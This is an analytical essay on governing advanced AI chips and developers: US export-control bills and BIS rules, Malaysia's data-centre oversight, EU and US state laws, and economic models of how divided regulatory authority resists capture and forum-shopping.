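The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the inventory. The text a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, because an operator who expects them can move the evidence. Rehman is an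 amateur with no legal training, but the point is sound. The final version may differ, although Eastland's sources described the changes to the three bills as minimal.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more oversight of such exports. It would limit the discretion of the administration, which had been loosening some controls while tightening others. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced BIS's presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its shipments to American customers, and required the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. The bill would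 also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, which might settle some of the doubt about BIS's authority.

The third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments over controls on firms such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and then impose American controls on those foreign firms. Lawmakers softened one provision, replacing a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that the firms get US permission.

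### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's government controls the land and the electricity but knows rather little about what the country's data centres do. By November, 55 of the 117 projects it had approved were operating. Johari said on 12 November that the government would pass a law requiring each data centre to disclose its electricity use and the number of AI chips it imports.

The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the plan will cover only chips subject to US export controls, and that the Digital Ministry doesn't expect to bring its data-centre bill to parliament before 2027. Johari's ministry had no details yet about the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, a Malaysian analyst, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many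 are colocation operators, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines, and they may not know who uses those machines.

Malaysia's public register will count only American-controlled chips, so Malaysia will mostly be checking what the US government wants it to check. This will help it show Washington that it isn't a smuggling route, which is a sensible aim for a country that depends on American supplies. But Malaysians won't be able to use the register to find out how much AI compute their country holds, because it could omit a cluster of Chinese-designed chips.

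### Laws that use compute to pick out developers

European laws and American state laws instead assign duties to developers based on the amount of computation in a training run, and do not regulate the chips themselves.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American developers who want European customers, but they don't let the Commission stop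 a training run in Texas or order a chip maker to withhold supplies.

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California is also introducing licensed private verifiers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Under these laws, state officials will learn things that a chip inspector would not, such as how a company plans to test a model before release. They can penalise a company that hides an incident,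 but they have no general power to forbid the training that led to it.

The main federal instrument for overseeing AI developers is voluntary. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. An auditor may discover a great deal, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that ignores the findings risks embarrassment and the White House's displeasure, not a legal penalty.

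### Companies and outsiders as authorities

Nvidia holds more practical power over chips than most governments do. In the week that Congress acted on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 to verify the identity and location of its chips, and will now do so during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*. It will also send people to check that chips are still where customers said they would be.

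An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia changed its mind when a law requiring tracking looked likely. Its tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data centre holds. Nvidia hasn't disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses to install the software. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to that customer, which for a neocloud might be worse than a fine. No legislature has set terms for such a decision, and a neocloud has no obvious place to appeal.

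Cloud companies already check who their customers are, at least to make sure that they pay. The November rule gives these checks a role in export control, because an exporter must now find out whether they are good enough. A cloud company sees names, payments and patterns of use, and can shut an account in minutes. But it earns money from the customers it is supposed to be suspicious of, and a tenant with a shell company and a competent lawyer can make it hard to establish who owns it. Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report that The Vanguard USA cites. That is just below the share at which BIS would consider a customer a data centre's main user, although the cap applies to new business and the BIS threshold to total compute.

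Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. Some are independent organisations, such as the American non-profit METR, and others are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023. They often understand a model better than any licensing officer could, but they rarely have a legal right to see it. The developer decides what to show them and when, and can go ahead whatever they find. Evaluators influence developers mainly through reports that customers, journalists or a regulator with the power to intervene might take seriously.

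Civil society can stop almost nothing itself. Campaign groups, academics and journalists can comment on draft rules, sue where the law gives them standing, and publish what they find, but they can't inspect a data centre, hold up a shipment or close an account. Publishing sometimes works, but it still depends on a government acting. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The United States soon blacklisted Speedmatrix, though US officials had been looking into its parent company for some time. Rehman, who isn't an American citizen, could only ask American readers to contact their representatives about the Chip Security Act's inspections, which will take place outside the United States.

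### The overrides

The most far-reaching override is American export law applied to foreign data centres. An operator abroad can break this law without dealing with an American company. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq (2026), even an operator that only houses a tenant's servers may be liable if the servers contain restricted chips. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years for criminal violations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can also put a company on its Entity List, which in practice cuts it off from American technology.

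BIS has extended the threat to foreign governments. In the rule's published summary, it warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five listed countries, it will consider how effective that country's own export controls are and how well its officials cooperate. The US government can therefore reward or punish other regulators for how they regulate.

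Inside the United States, the federal government has been trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to displace it. In the meantime, a state that can do without the money may keep its law. California can appeal to a constitution and federal courts, so its position is much stronger than Malaysia's.

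Britain had no such protection when it lost early access to American models. In September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The institute was the best-funded government body of its kind and by most accounts competent, but it had no legal right to the models and no way to compel their owners to share them.

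The United States reversed the policy in October, after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan also credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked by a reporter how durable the arrangement was, he said that anyone relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode gives some support to the view that independent authorities adjust to one another, since Britain regained its access. But the United States restored that access as a favour, and a future administration could withdraw it just as quickly. Companies can withhold access too. Bloomberg had previously reported that Anthropic didn't share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute or explain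 why.

### A Chinese-owned tenant in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 10,000 H100 chips. Since last year, it has rented 2,000 of them to a tenant that is registered in Singapore, has its ultimate parent company in Shenzhen, and pays on time.

The 2,000 chips come to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the American threshold of 12 million. The operator therefore needs a BIS licence by mid-February to keep serving the tenant. The original import was probably legal under BIS's reading of its 2023 rule, because the tenant uses only a fifth of the data centre and so isn't the main user. If the tenant cuts its order to 700 chips, or about 11 million TPP, the operator will no longer need a licence to serve it, as long as no other Chinese-owned customer takes the total back over the threshold. Any new chips will need a licence either way, because they are coming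 to Malaysia and the operator isn't American.

Malaysian officials may not know that the tenant exists. Their export rules cover the movement of chips, and these chips haven't moved since they arrived. If parliament passes the disclosure law as Johari has described it, officials will get a count of the chips, and his ministry has begun to gather information on customers. Fleet Intelligence won't help much either, since a chip that stays in Johor passes a location check whoever is renting it. Only the operator regularly sees the tenant, and it could lose a fifth of its business by asking hard questions.

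If Malaysia accepts the tenant but BIS refuses the licence, BIS will prevail, because an operator that defies it may never receive another Nvidia chip. If BIS approves and Malaysia objects, Malaysia can still block the tenant at this site by using its own laws or by withholding power and permits, but the tenant may then rent in another country under the same American licence rules. On paper both governments can refuse, but only an American refusal applies to the tenant worldwide.

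Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that says it takes its US export obligations "extremely seriously". On 12 November Johari, a Malaysian minister, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. On 18 November, after Washington announced its new AI chip rule, he told data centre operators they should comply, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. By 24 November officials were verifying the facts about Speedmatrix, and Johari was referring questions about a police investigation to another minister. His ministry was still asking Washington what the rule meant and hadn't issued an official notice on it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

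By then the United States had put seven companies linked to the affair on the Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes how Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data centre in the country not to house or serve them. Malaysia had its own reasons to keep smugglers out, and had restricted the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025, well before this scandal. Its trade ministry checked the list against its records and found that one of the companies, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian entity and neither ran nor rented a data centre there. Washington lacked this local knowledge, which is the kind the Ostroms expected small authorities to have. Malaysia used it to correct an entry on the American list, but had no say in whether the list should exist.

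### How polycentric is it?

Who holds authority differs between chips and models. Regulators of models are fairly independent of one another. The European Commission can keep a model out of a market of some 450 million people, and no American agency can take that power away, though the US government can penalize its use. California can collect incident reports unless Congress or a court prevents it. The two authorities have different thresholds and overlapping remits, and a developer that wants customers in both places has to satisfy both.

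Authority over chips appears to center on BIS, which can intervene at almost every stage up to hosting, while the many other authorities mostly adjust to it. The Netherlands and Taiwan are the main exceptions, because nobody can soon replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories, and the Match Act allows for negotiation with allies before compulsion. Malaysia has land, power and permits, which are easier to find elsewhere. It narrowly passes the test that each authority should have at least one power the others can't remove, while Britain's AI Security Institute fails it.

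China is a separate centre, with its own government and chip designers, and American controls give it a strong reason to become more independent. Its authorities and BIS respond to each other's moves but share hardly any rules, and Vincent Ostrom thought shared rules were necessary for a polycentric order.

In the dominant state, the White House and Congress do not always act together. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful campaign to keep an earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence package. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A year later the committees approved three bills that Nvidia had less reason to support, and the company promised to work with Congress. Eastland describes Trump as a close ally of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that Trump helped engineer Huang's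 return after an 11-day absence from the post in November. Committees of both houses can act without waiting for the president, which is useful when he is that close to the largest company his officials regulate.

These American checks do much less for people outside the United States. A senator can publicly criticise BIS for wrongly approving a sale. When BIS wrongly cuts off a data centre in Johor, the operator can reapply, submit a comment by 19 January or hire a lawyer in Washington, and its government can ask for clarification.

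## How dividing authority can resist capture

Several authorities can be harder for a chip buyer to capture than one, as supporters of polycentric oversight often claim, but this depends on how the authorities' decisions combine. If the buyer needs approval from every authority, it has to capture all of them. If it needs approval from only one, each extra authority gives it another chance to capture one. The difficulty also depends on whether the methods that worked on one authority will work on the next.

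### Routes to capture

Money is the most obvious route to capture. A company can bribe an official, but it can also lawfully hire lobbyists, donate to campaigns and fund friendly research. In some industries, fees from the regulated firms make up much of the regulator's budget. According to the sponsor of the Gain AI Act, Nvidia's campaign against it cost very little for a company of that size.

Career prospects can also lead to capture, though less visibly. A food inspector who leaves government could work for any of thousands of companies. An official who understands advanced AI chips has far fewer possible employers, and most of them are companies the official has been regulating. The official may therefore avoid antagonizing a future employer, even if no company offers anything improper.

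A regulator may also depend on the firm for information. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, treat a regulatory agency as a go-between that a government uses because the firm knows things the government doesn't. Economists call the profit a firm makes from the government's ignorance its information rent. An agency that discovers the truth can report it, or keep quiet in return for a share of the rent. With compute, the agency may need the firm's help to discover the truth. For example, an honest inspector from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who relies on Nvidia's tracking software can still make mistakes in Nvidia's favour.

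Finally, a company can get around even an honest regulator by lobbying the legislature. In 1913 the American telephone company AT&T settled a dispute with the Justice Department by promising, among other things, to connect independent companies to its network. It then lobbied Congress, which in 1921 exempted its purchases of other companies from antitrust law. Aubert and Laffont write that this made much of the earlier promise irrelevant and that AT&T went on to buy aggressively.

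When a few firms hold most of the technical knowledge, they can probably capture regulators most effectively through the information regulators rely on and their career prospects. Such influence is hard to prosecute because it need not involve a crime. Political pressure is also strong if a government sees those firms as national assets. Bribery is possible, but a company with allies in high office has less need for it.

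### Separation and the price of silence

Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that a government may reduce capture by splitting the work among several regulators, even if it can't be sure that any of them is honest. The steps below follow their reasoning, with invented figures for a cloud company.

1. The company is hiding two facts: one of its customers has a forbidden owner, and it has more chips than it declared. It gains $10 million if both facts stay hidden. If one comes out, hiding the other is worth only $3 million.

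2. The government appoints one regulator, who discovers both facts. The regulator can report them or sell silence, for which the company would pay up to $10 million.

3. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make reporting worth at least as much as the bribe. It could offer a large reward. It could also write cruder rules that leave the company less to gain from secrecy, but these would make the regulation itself worse.

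4. The government instead appoints two regulators. One investigates owners and the other counts chips, and neither knows what the other has found. If the chip counter stays silent, hiding the owner is worth $7 million to the company, the difference between $10 million and $3 million. If the chip counter reports, hiding the owner is worth only $3 million.

5. A regulator who wants to name a price that the company will certainly accept can therefore ask for only $3 million. The government can outbid the company by offering each regulator slightly more than that, or about $6 million in total instead of $10 million.

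When one regulator reports, the other can charge less for staying silent. A single regulator would take this loss into account before reporting the first fact, but two separate regulators don't. Promotion or public credit might work as a reward instead of cash, although a promotion would have to be very valuable to compete with $3 million.

The result depends on regulators making only safe offers, ones the company would accept whatever the other regulator has found. A reckless regulator might demand $7 million and hope that the chip counter has reported nothing. A more serious problem is that the two regulators may collude. Together they could sell both secrets for $10 million and take $5 million each, which is more than the reward for honesty. Aubert and Laffont call the assumption that separated regulators won't collude the major weakness of this family of arguments. If the regulators collude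 perfectly, the government in effect has only one. Governments can make collusion harder by controlling what each regulator learns, but this reduces the benefit of having two.

Authorities that never share information are fragmented rather than polycentric, but the protection in this model comes from each authority not knowing what the others have found. Authorities could partly resolve this conflict by filing their findings before seeing each other's, then sharing everything. An export office, for example, would have to record who it thinks owns a tenant before learning whether the safety inspector had noticed anything odd.

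Separation has other costs. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found in a related model that having two regulators instead of one reduced the firm's information rent but made production less efficient.

### Separating inspectors from investigators

A government can also divide oversight into monitoring before an accident and monitoring after it. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, modelled a firm that can pay for safety or save the money and run a higher risk of an accident. Because the firm has limited liability, the threat of paying for the damage isn't enough to make it careful. The government therefore uses inspections beforehand, investigations afterwards, or both.

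If one office both inspects a firm and investigates its accidents, the firm can spread its bribes over a long relationship. This matters because Hiriart and colleagues assume that the difficulty of paying a bribe rises faster than its size. If the difficulty grows with the square of the amount, for example, one payment of $2 million is twice as difficult as two payments of $1 million. When a different office investigates accidents, the firm and its corrupt inspector can't spread the payments as easily, and they risk the investigators uncovering both the carelessness and the bribe. Preventing capture then costs the government less, so it benefits from doing more of both kinds of monitoring.

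Both offices in this model try to find out how careful the firm was, so the government doesn't need to divide the information between them, as it does in Laffont and Martimort's model. This makes the model easier to apply to a data centre, where two inspectors would probably see much the same things.

Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, run airports and air traffic control, license airlines and crews, and investigate accidents. Concern about its independence from the industry grew until the government gave the investigations to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it merged the office that developed its safety policy with the office that oversaw safety. Hiriart and colleagues doubted this was wise. By the same reasoning, an office that licenses a large AI cluster shouldn't also lead the inquiry when something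 goes wrong there, because it would be investigating its own decision as well as the company's.

### Redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article by describing a flight he was on that had rudder trouble but landed safely. The pilot explained that he had compensated by using other features of the plane. Landau observed that an airliner is "a very redundant system", and that this redundancy makes it both reliable and adaptable.

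Public administrators of the time mostly wanted to eliminate duplication. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives the example of Robert McNamara's budgeting system at the Pentagon, which was meant to expose duplication, such as the Navy and the Air Force each building a fighter aircraft, and replace it with a single best solution. Landau thought this overlooked a trade-off that engineers knew well. An engineer can spend heavily trying to make a component that never fails, or install several ordinary ones so that a single failure does no harm, which is usually much cheaper.

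The political scientist Jonathan Bendor uses a car's brakes to illustrate the benefit of redundancy in *Parallel Systems*, in a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street. If each brake circuit can stop the car alone and has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that two independent circuits both fail is 1 in 100. With three, it is 1 in 1,000.

If the export office has been captured, a safety regulator may still stop a chip shipment, provided it hears about the shipment in time and has the power to refuse it by itself. A second office that only receives an annual summary of approved licences therefore provides little redundancy. Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* distinguishes "true redundancy" from three arrangements that resemble it: expanded capacity, portfolio diversification and mission overlap. For example, two inspectorates that visit different data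 centres give a country more inspectors without providing a second check on any one site.

Unlike brakes, officials also have aims of their own. According to Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, earlier work treated agencies' actions as given and so left out problems such as competition and collective action. In Ting's model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want something different from the politician who employs them. An authority that knows a second one will check the same shipment may check it less carefully, and Bendor's multiplication doesn't account for this.

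### Rivalry

A second authority is more useful if it has a reason to look for trouble. Aubert and Laffont describe a model of this by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. Suppose a government rewards an official only when the evidence leads to a decision. Evidence that a chip buyer is trustworthy supports approval, and evidence that it is dangerous supports refusal. If the official finds both, they cancel out, so there is no decision and no reward. An official who has already found a reason to approve therefore has no incentive to look for danger. The government can do better by employing two officials, one to look for each kind of evidence, since neither minds undermining the other's case.

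Congress may have created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 partly to give the Justice Department a rival. The commission was meant to promote competition, and in practice its remit was very close to the department's antitrust work. The public explanation was that the department had too much to do, but Aubert and Laffont point out that a specialised bureau inside the department would have solved that problem. They think it more likely that Congress wanted competition between regulators to limit each one's discretion. Congress also found a commission easier to control than a department, so the rivalry weakened the executive's hold on antitrust enforcement and strengthened that of Congress.

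Groups outside government can also act as the rival. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988) considers a regulator that may identify with the industry, and advocacy groups that can use a public hearing to change a proposed rule. This works best when the hearing comes before the rule takes effect. BIS's November rule on renting chips took effect two months before the deadline for comments, so any objections from advocacy groups came too late to change the rule before it applied.

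Some kinds of rivalry are less useful. According to Reason's *Double Trouble* (2014), US government auditors found that eight organisations shared the Defense Department's work on missing service personnel and routinely fought over turf, which made the missing people harder to find. Li (2019) argues that a model of competition between agencies has to account for their tendency to expand and their strategic behaviour when their jurisdictions overlap. If an export office gets credit only for its own discoveries, it may hide a lead from the safety regulator until it can claim the case. Authorities therefore need to benefit from exposing a failure even when another office completes the investigation.

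Having two authorities audit each other is also risky. Aubert and Laffont cite work by Laffont and Meleu showing that this arrangement makes collusion easier, because each authority can keep quiet about the other in exchange for the same treatment. Three authorities could avoid this direct exchange if each audited the next one in a circle, though all three might still collude.

Overlapping information helps here, whereas Laffont and Martimort's argument relied on dividing information. If two inspectorates count the chips in the same building and get 9,000 and 10,000, at least one is mistaken or lying. A government can't make this comparison if each inspectorate sees something different. Oversight may work best when authorities check some of the same facts but depend on different people for their money, staff and instructions.

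### How many approvals to require

Suppose a buyer who should not have advanced chips applies to three authorities and has a 0.2 probability of capturing each one. Suppose also, for now, that the outcomes are independent, so capturing one authority does not change the probability of capturing the others.

Under alternative authority, approval from any one of the three authorities is enough. The buyer fails only if all three resist, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. It therefore gets its chips with probability 0.488. A single authority would have approved the sale with probability 0.2, so adding two authorities more than doubles the risk.

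Under cumulative authority, the buyer needs all three approvals, and the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. With a quorum of two out of three, the probability is 0.104. The buyer can capture exactly two authorities in three ways, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, for a total of 0.096, and the chance of capturing all three adds 0.008.

If every authority must approve a purchase, dividing authority also makes it more likely that an honest buyer will be refused. Suppose each authority also has a 0.2 probability of wrongly refusing an honest buyer, because its staff make a mistake or because one of the buyer's competitors has captured it.

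| Approvals required | Wrongful approval of a dangerous buyer | Wrongful refusal of an honest buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.488 |

Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends on how many buyers are dangerous and how much harm they could do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications come from dangerous buyers. If two of the three authorities must approve a sale, about one dangerous buyer gets through, and the authorities wrongly refuse about 103 honest ones. If all three must approve, almost no dangerous buyer gets through, but they wrongly refuse about 483 honest ones. Requiring the third approval therefore stops roughly one more dangerous sale but blocks about 380 more honest ones. A government might accept that trade-off for a cluster large enough to train the most dangerous systems, but it would be absurd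 for a university buying a few dozen chips.

The two dangers are reversed for a power to disable chips. If all three authorities must consent, by signature or cryptographic key, the owner of a dangerous cluster can keep it running by capturing just one of them. With the figures above, the owner succeeds with probability 0.488. Requiring agreement before any action protects against wrongful action by the authorities, but makes them more likely to fail to act when they should.

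### Common causes

The calculations so far assumed that authorities are independent, but real authorities seldom are. Aircraft designers have made the same assumption about safety systems. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and engineers considered it practically impossible for all three to fail. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris cut lines in all three systems.

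A common cause, in compute oversight, is one pressure that captures or disables several authorities at once. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the dangerous buyer has something that wins over all three authorities together, such as an order from the president. Each authority's total risk is still 0.2. Its separate risk in the other cases must then be about 0.111, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 is 0.2. The probability that the buyer captures all three is

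0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101.

The risk was 0.008 before, so it is now more than 12 times as high, although examining the authorities one at a time would show no change. If two approvals are enough, the risk rises less, from 0.104 to about 0.131. If one is enough, the risk falls from 0.488 to about 0.368, because the buyer's successes now tend to occur together rather than separately.

Adding more authorities can't solve this problem. With ten authorities, all required to approve, the buyer's chance of capturing every one would be about one in ten million if they were independent, but the common cause keeps it at 0.1. Two independent authorities would do better, at 0.04. Even if the common cause has a probability of only 0.02, the buyer still captures all three authorities with probability 0.026, about three times the figure for full independence. Independence therefore matters more than the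 number of authorities, and a government with money for a new authority might do better to spend it on making two existing ones less alike.

Several things could compromise many overseers of compute at once. The White House can give instructions to many American agencies at the same time. Inspectors in different countries may rely on the same Nvidia location data. If three regulators all hire from the same few companies and their staff all hope to return there, the industry has influence over all three without lobbying each one. AT&T succeeded in a similar way in 1921, because Congress could change the law for every federal enforcer at once.

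### What makes authorities independent

A statute can declare an authority independent without making it so. Four arrangements matter more in practice.

- Funding. An authority is safer if no single government or company can cut its income soon after an unwelcome decision. Fees from chip companies avoid dependence on the treasury but create dependence on the industry. Multi-year budgets from more than one source are harder to use as a threat.
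- Appointment. Different people should choose the heads of different authorities, for fixed terms that don't all end together. If one president can replace all three heads in the same month, the three approvals may amount to one.
- Information. Each authority needs some way of finding things out without asking the regulated company or another authority. It might inspect sites itself, buy satellite images or test a sample of chips in its own laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute had no such way to study unreleased American models.
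- Jurisdiction. Nobody should be able to remove a case from an authority because of how it is likely to decide. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, models legislatures that use jurisdictions and budgets to control agencies whose aims differ from their own. This control may be legitimate, but it gives anyone who captures the legislature a way to reach every agency below it.

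Authorities may also differ in whom they serve. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, recommend viewing government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and tools. An energy regulator that answers to electricity customers has little reason to share a trade ministry's interest in sales, so an argument may persuade one but not the other. Different constituencies won't help, though, if a president or prime minister can overrule both bodies.

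A government can test whether its authorities fail independently by comparing their mistakes. Suppose auditors later identify 500 buyers whom two authorities should have refused, and find that each authority approved 100 of them. If the failures were independent, the auditors would expect both authorities to have approved about 20 buyers in common. With the 0.1 common cause described above, they would expect about 56. A large overlap shows that the second authority is adding less protection than its error rate alone would imply. It doesn't prove capture, since some buyers may just have had unusually convincing papers, but auditors can then look for the reason in shared files, staff or instructions.

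Planted applications from fictitious buyers can reveal shared errors sooner. They are less effective at revealing capture, because a fictitious buyer can't offer officials jobs or call on friends in government.

### What the evidence supports

Economists seem to have modeled the separation of regulators more often than they have tested it directly. This is partly because successful capture leaves little evidence, and partly because governments often split up a regulator after a scandal, so a comparison may only show that troubled industries get more regulators. The police studies by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues measured service and cost, so they can't show whether dividing authority prevents capture.

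After corruption in the French railways led to several scandals, the central government increased its own control in 1880. At nearly the same time, Americans responded to similar trouble by limiting government intervention, to take discretion away from local politicians. Aubert and Laffont attribute the difference to French confidence that the central government was honest and acted in the public interest. The comparison doesn't show which remedy reduced capture.

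Field research on water regulators in Asia, Latin America and Africa found political interference in many cases, as well as subtler kinds of capture, but the extent and the effect on regulation varied. According to a summary by CUTS CCIER, a research centre on regulation, regulators could still balance the interests of investors and consumers where outside institutions limited both arbitrary government action and private influence. This supports the idea that a regulator needs outside checks, but it doesn't show that two regulators resist capture better than one.

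The theory is mixed as well. In *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, Fiocco and Scarpa model two monopolies that sell substitutes and can partly capture their regulators. When regulators know the firms' costs, two agencies set lower prices than one, but taxpayers pay so much in subsidies that a single agency does better overall. When costs are hidden and lobbying is effective enough, there is a trade-off. Separate agencies then have an advantage, according to the paper, because one firm's lobbying no longer harms the other. Chips and data centres are used together, not as substitutes, so the result may not apply to them. Aubert and Laffont quote a warning from Bardhan and Mookherjee that generalisations about relative capture are "hazardous on the basis of theory alone".

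Recent writing on AI doesn't settle the question either. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a polycentric system in which people, states, companies and AI systems check one another's power. They draw on the constitutional principles of federalism and separated powers, and describe their arguments as largely conceptual. They say their mechanisms presuppose a structure of government capable of distributing power. That condition is reasonable for a constitutional theory, but it assumes much of what a test of capture would need to establish, because a captured authority keeps its formal powers and uses them to serve someone else's interests.

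*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a more formal account of how institutions might keep AI systems and the people who work with them serving an organisation's aims. It treats Ostrom's design principles as "alignment operators". Harré defines these as mechanisms that promote cooperation by changing how people and AI systems interact, so the beneficial effect is part of the definition. The framework can help explain why members of a firm might cooperate under good rules, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a chip company can't capture the officials who apply the rules.

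### Several weak authorities or one strong one

Critics of divided authority object that a large company can capture several weak bodies more easily than one strong one. A single agency can afford good engineers, pay them well enough to stay, and attract constant attention from journalists and legislators. If the government divides the same budget three ways, each office may be too small to check what the companies tell it.

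The history of American utility regulation gives this objection some support. Cities regulated their own utilities at first. Some city governments were corrupt, some extorted money from the firms, and others couldn't cope with companies that operated in several places, so states set up commissions. Economic models also partly support the objection. Aubert and Laffont cite one in which local authorities are better informed than the centre but leave more information rent to the firms they regulate. In another, by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several officials each demand a bribe without considering what the others charge, and together they take too much.

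Aubert and Laffont reply that Shleifer and Vishny leave out the government's response. A government that knows its regulators are separate can set their rewards so that they do better by being honest, as in Laffont and Martimort's model. This is a good reply where the government is honest and competent enough to set such rewards. Aubert and Laffont say that in poorer countries separation has greater benefits but is also more expensive to enforce. The same may be true wherever a few companies have far more money and expertise than the state.

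Whether three weak authorities resist capture better than one strong agency depends on how many the buyer must capture and whether their risks are independent. Suppose the strong agency has a 0.05 probability of capture and each weak authority has a 0.2 probability. If the buyer must capture all three weak authorities, and their risks are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.008. The weak authorities therefore do better than the strong agency, and would do so as long as each one's risk stayed below about 0.37. If capturing two is enough, they do worse unless each one's risk is below about 0.135. With the 0.1 common cause, the strong agency does better under all three rules.

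Adam Smith, whom Aubert and Laffont also quote, thought that abuses in local administration were "almost always very trifling" compared with those of a great empire. A captured local office does less damage if its decisions apply only locally. But if the office can approve a chip sale for the whole world, the damage is no longer contained, and its small staff and budget are purely a weakness.

The best answer to the objection may be to divide decisions without dividing all the expertise. Three authorities could share an expensive laboratory for examining chips, much as small police departments shared crime laboratories, and still decide separately what to do about its findings. But a company that captured the laboratory could mislead all three, so each authority would need the right to send some samples elsewhere without telling the laboratory which ones.

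## Choosing the most lenient authority

Forum-shopping is when a company chooses, from several available authorities, the one it expects to be most lenient. A company that can find an authority that is already lenient doesn't need to capture one. Forum-shopping requires no bribe and often breaks no law. A company can do it when approval from one authority is enough, when it can tell in advance which authority is most lenient, and when going there costs less than it saves.

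### Three authorities and one company

Suppose three authorities could each oversee a company's training run, and their rules score 3, 5 and 8 for strictness on a ten-point scale. A 3 might mean a short written declaration, and an 8 might mean outside testing before and during the run.

Under alternative authority, the company needs only one approval, so it goes to the first authority and faces a strictness of 3. If the strictest authority raises its demands from 8 to 10, nothing changes for this company. Under cumulative authority, the company has to satisfy all three and faces 8, and it no longer matters how lenient the first one is. A reformer should therefore work on the most lenient authority in one arrangement and on the strictest in the other. (This assumes that the demands differ only in degree. If one authority orders the company to publish what another orders it to keep secret,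 the company may be unable to satisfy both.)

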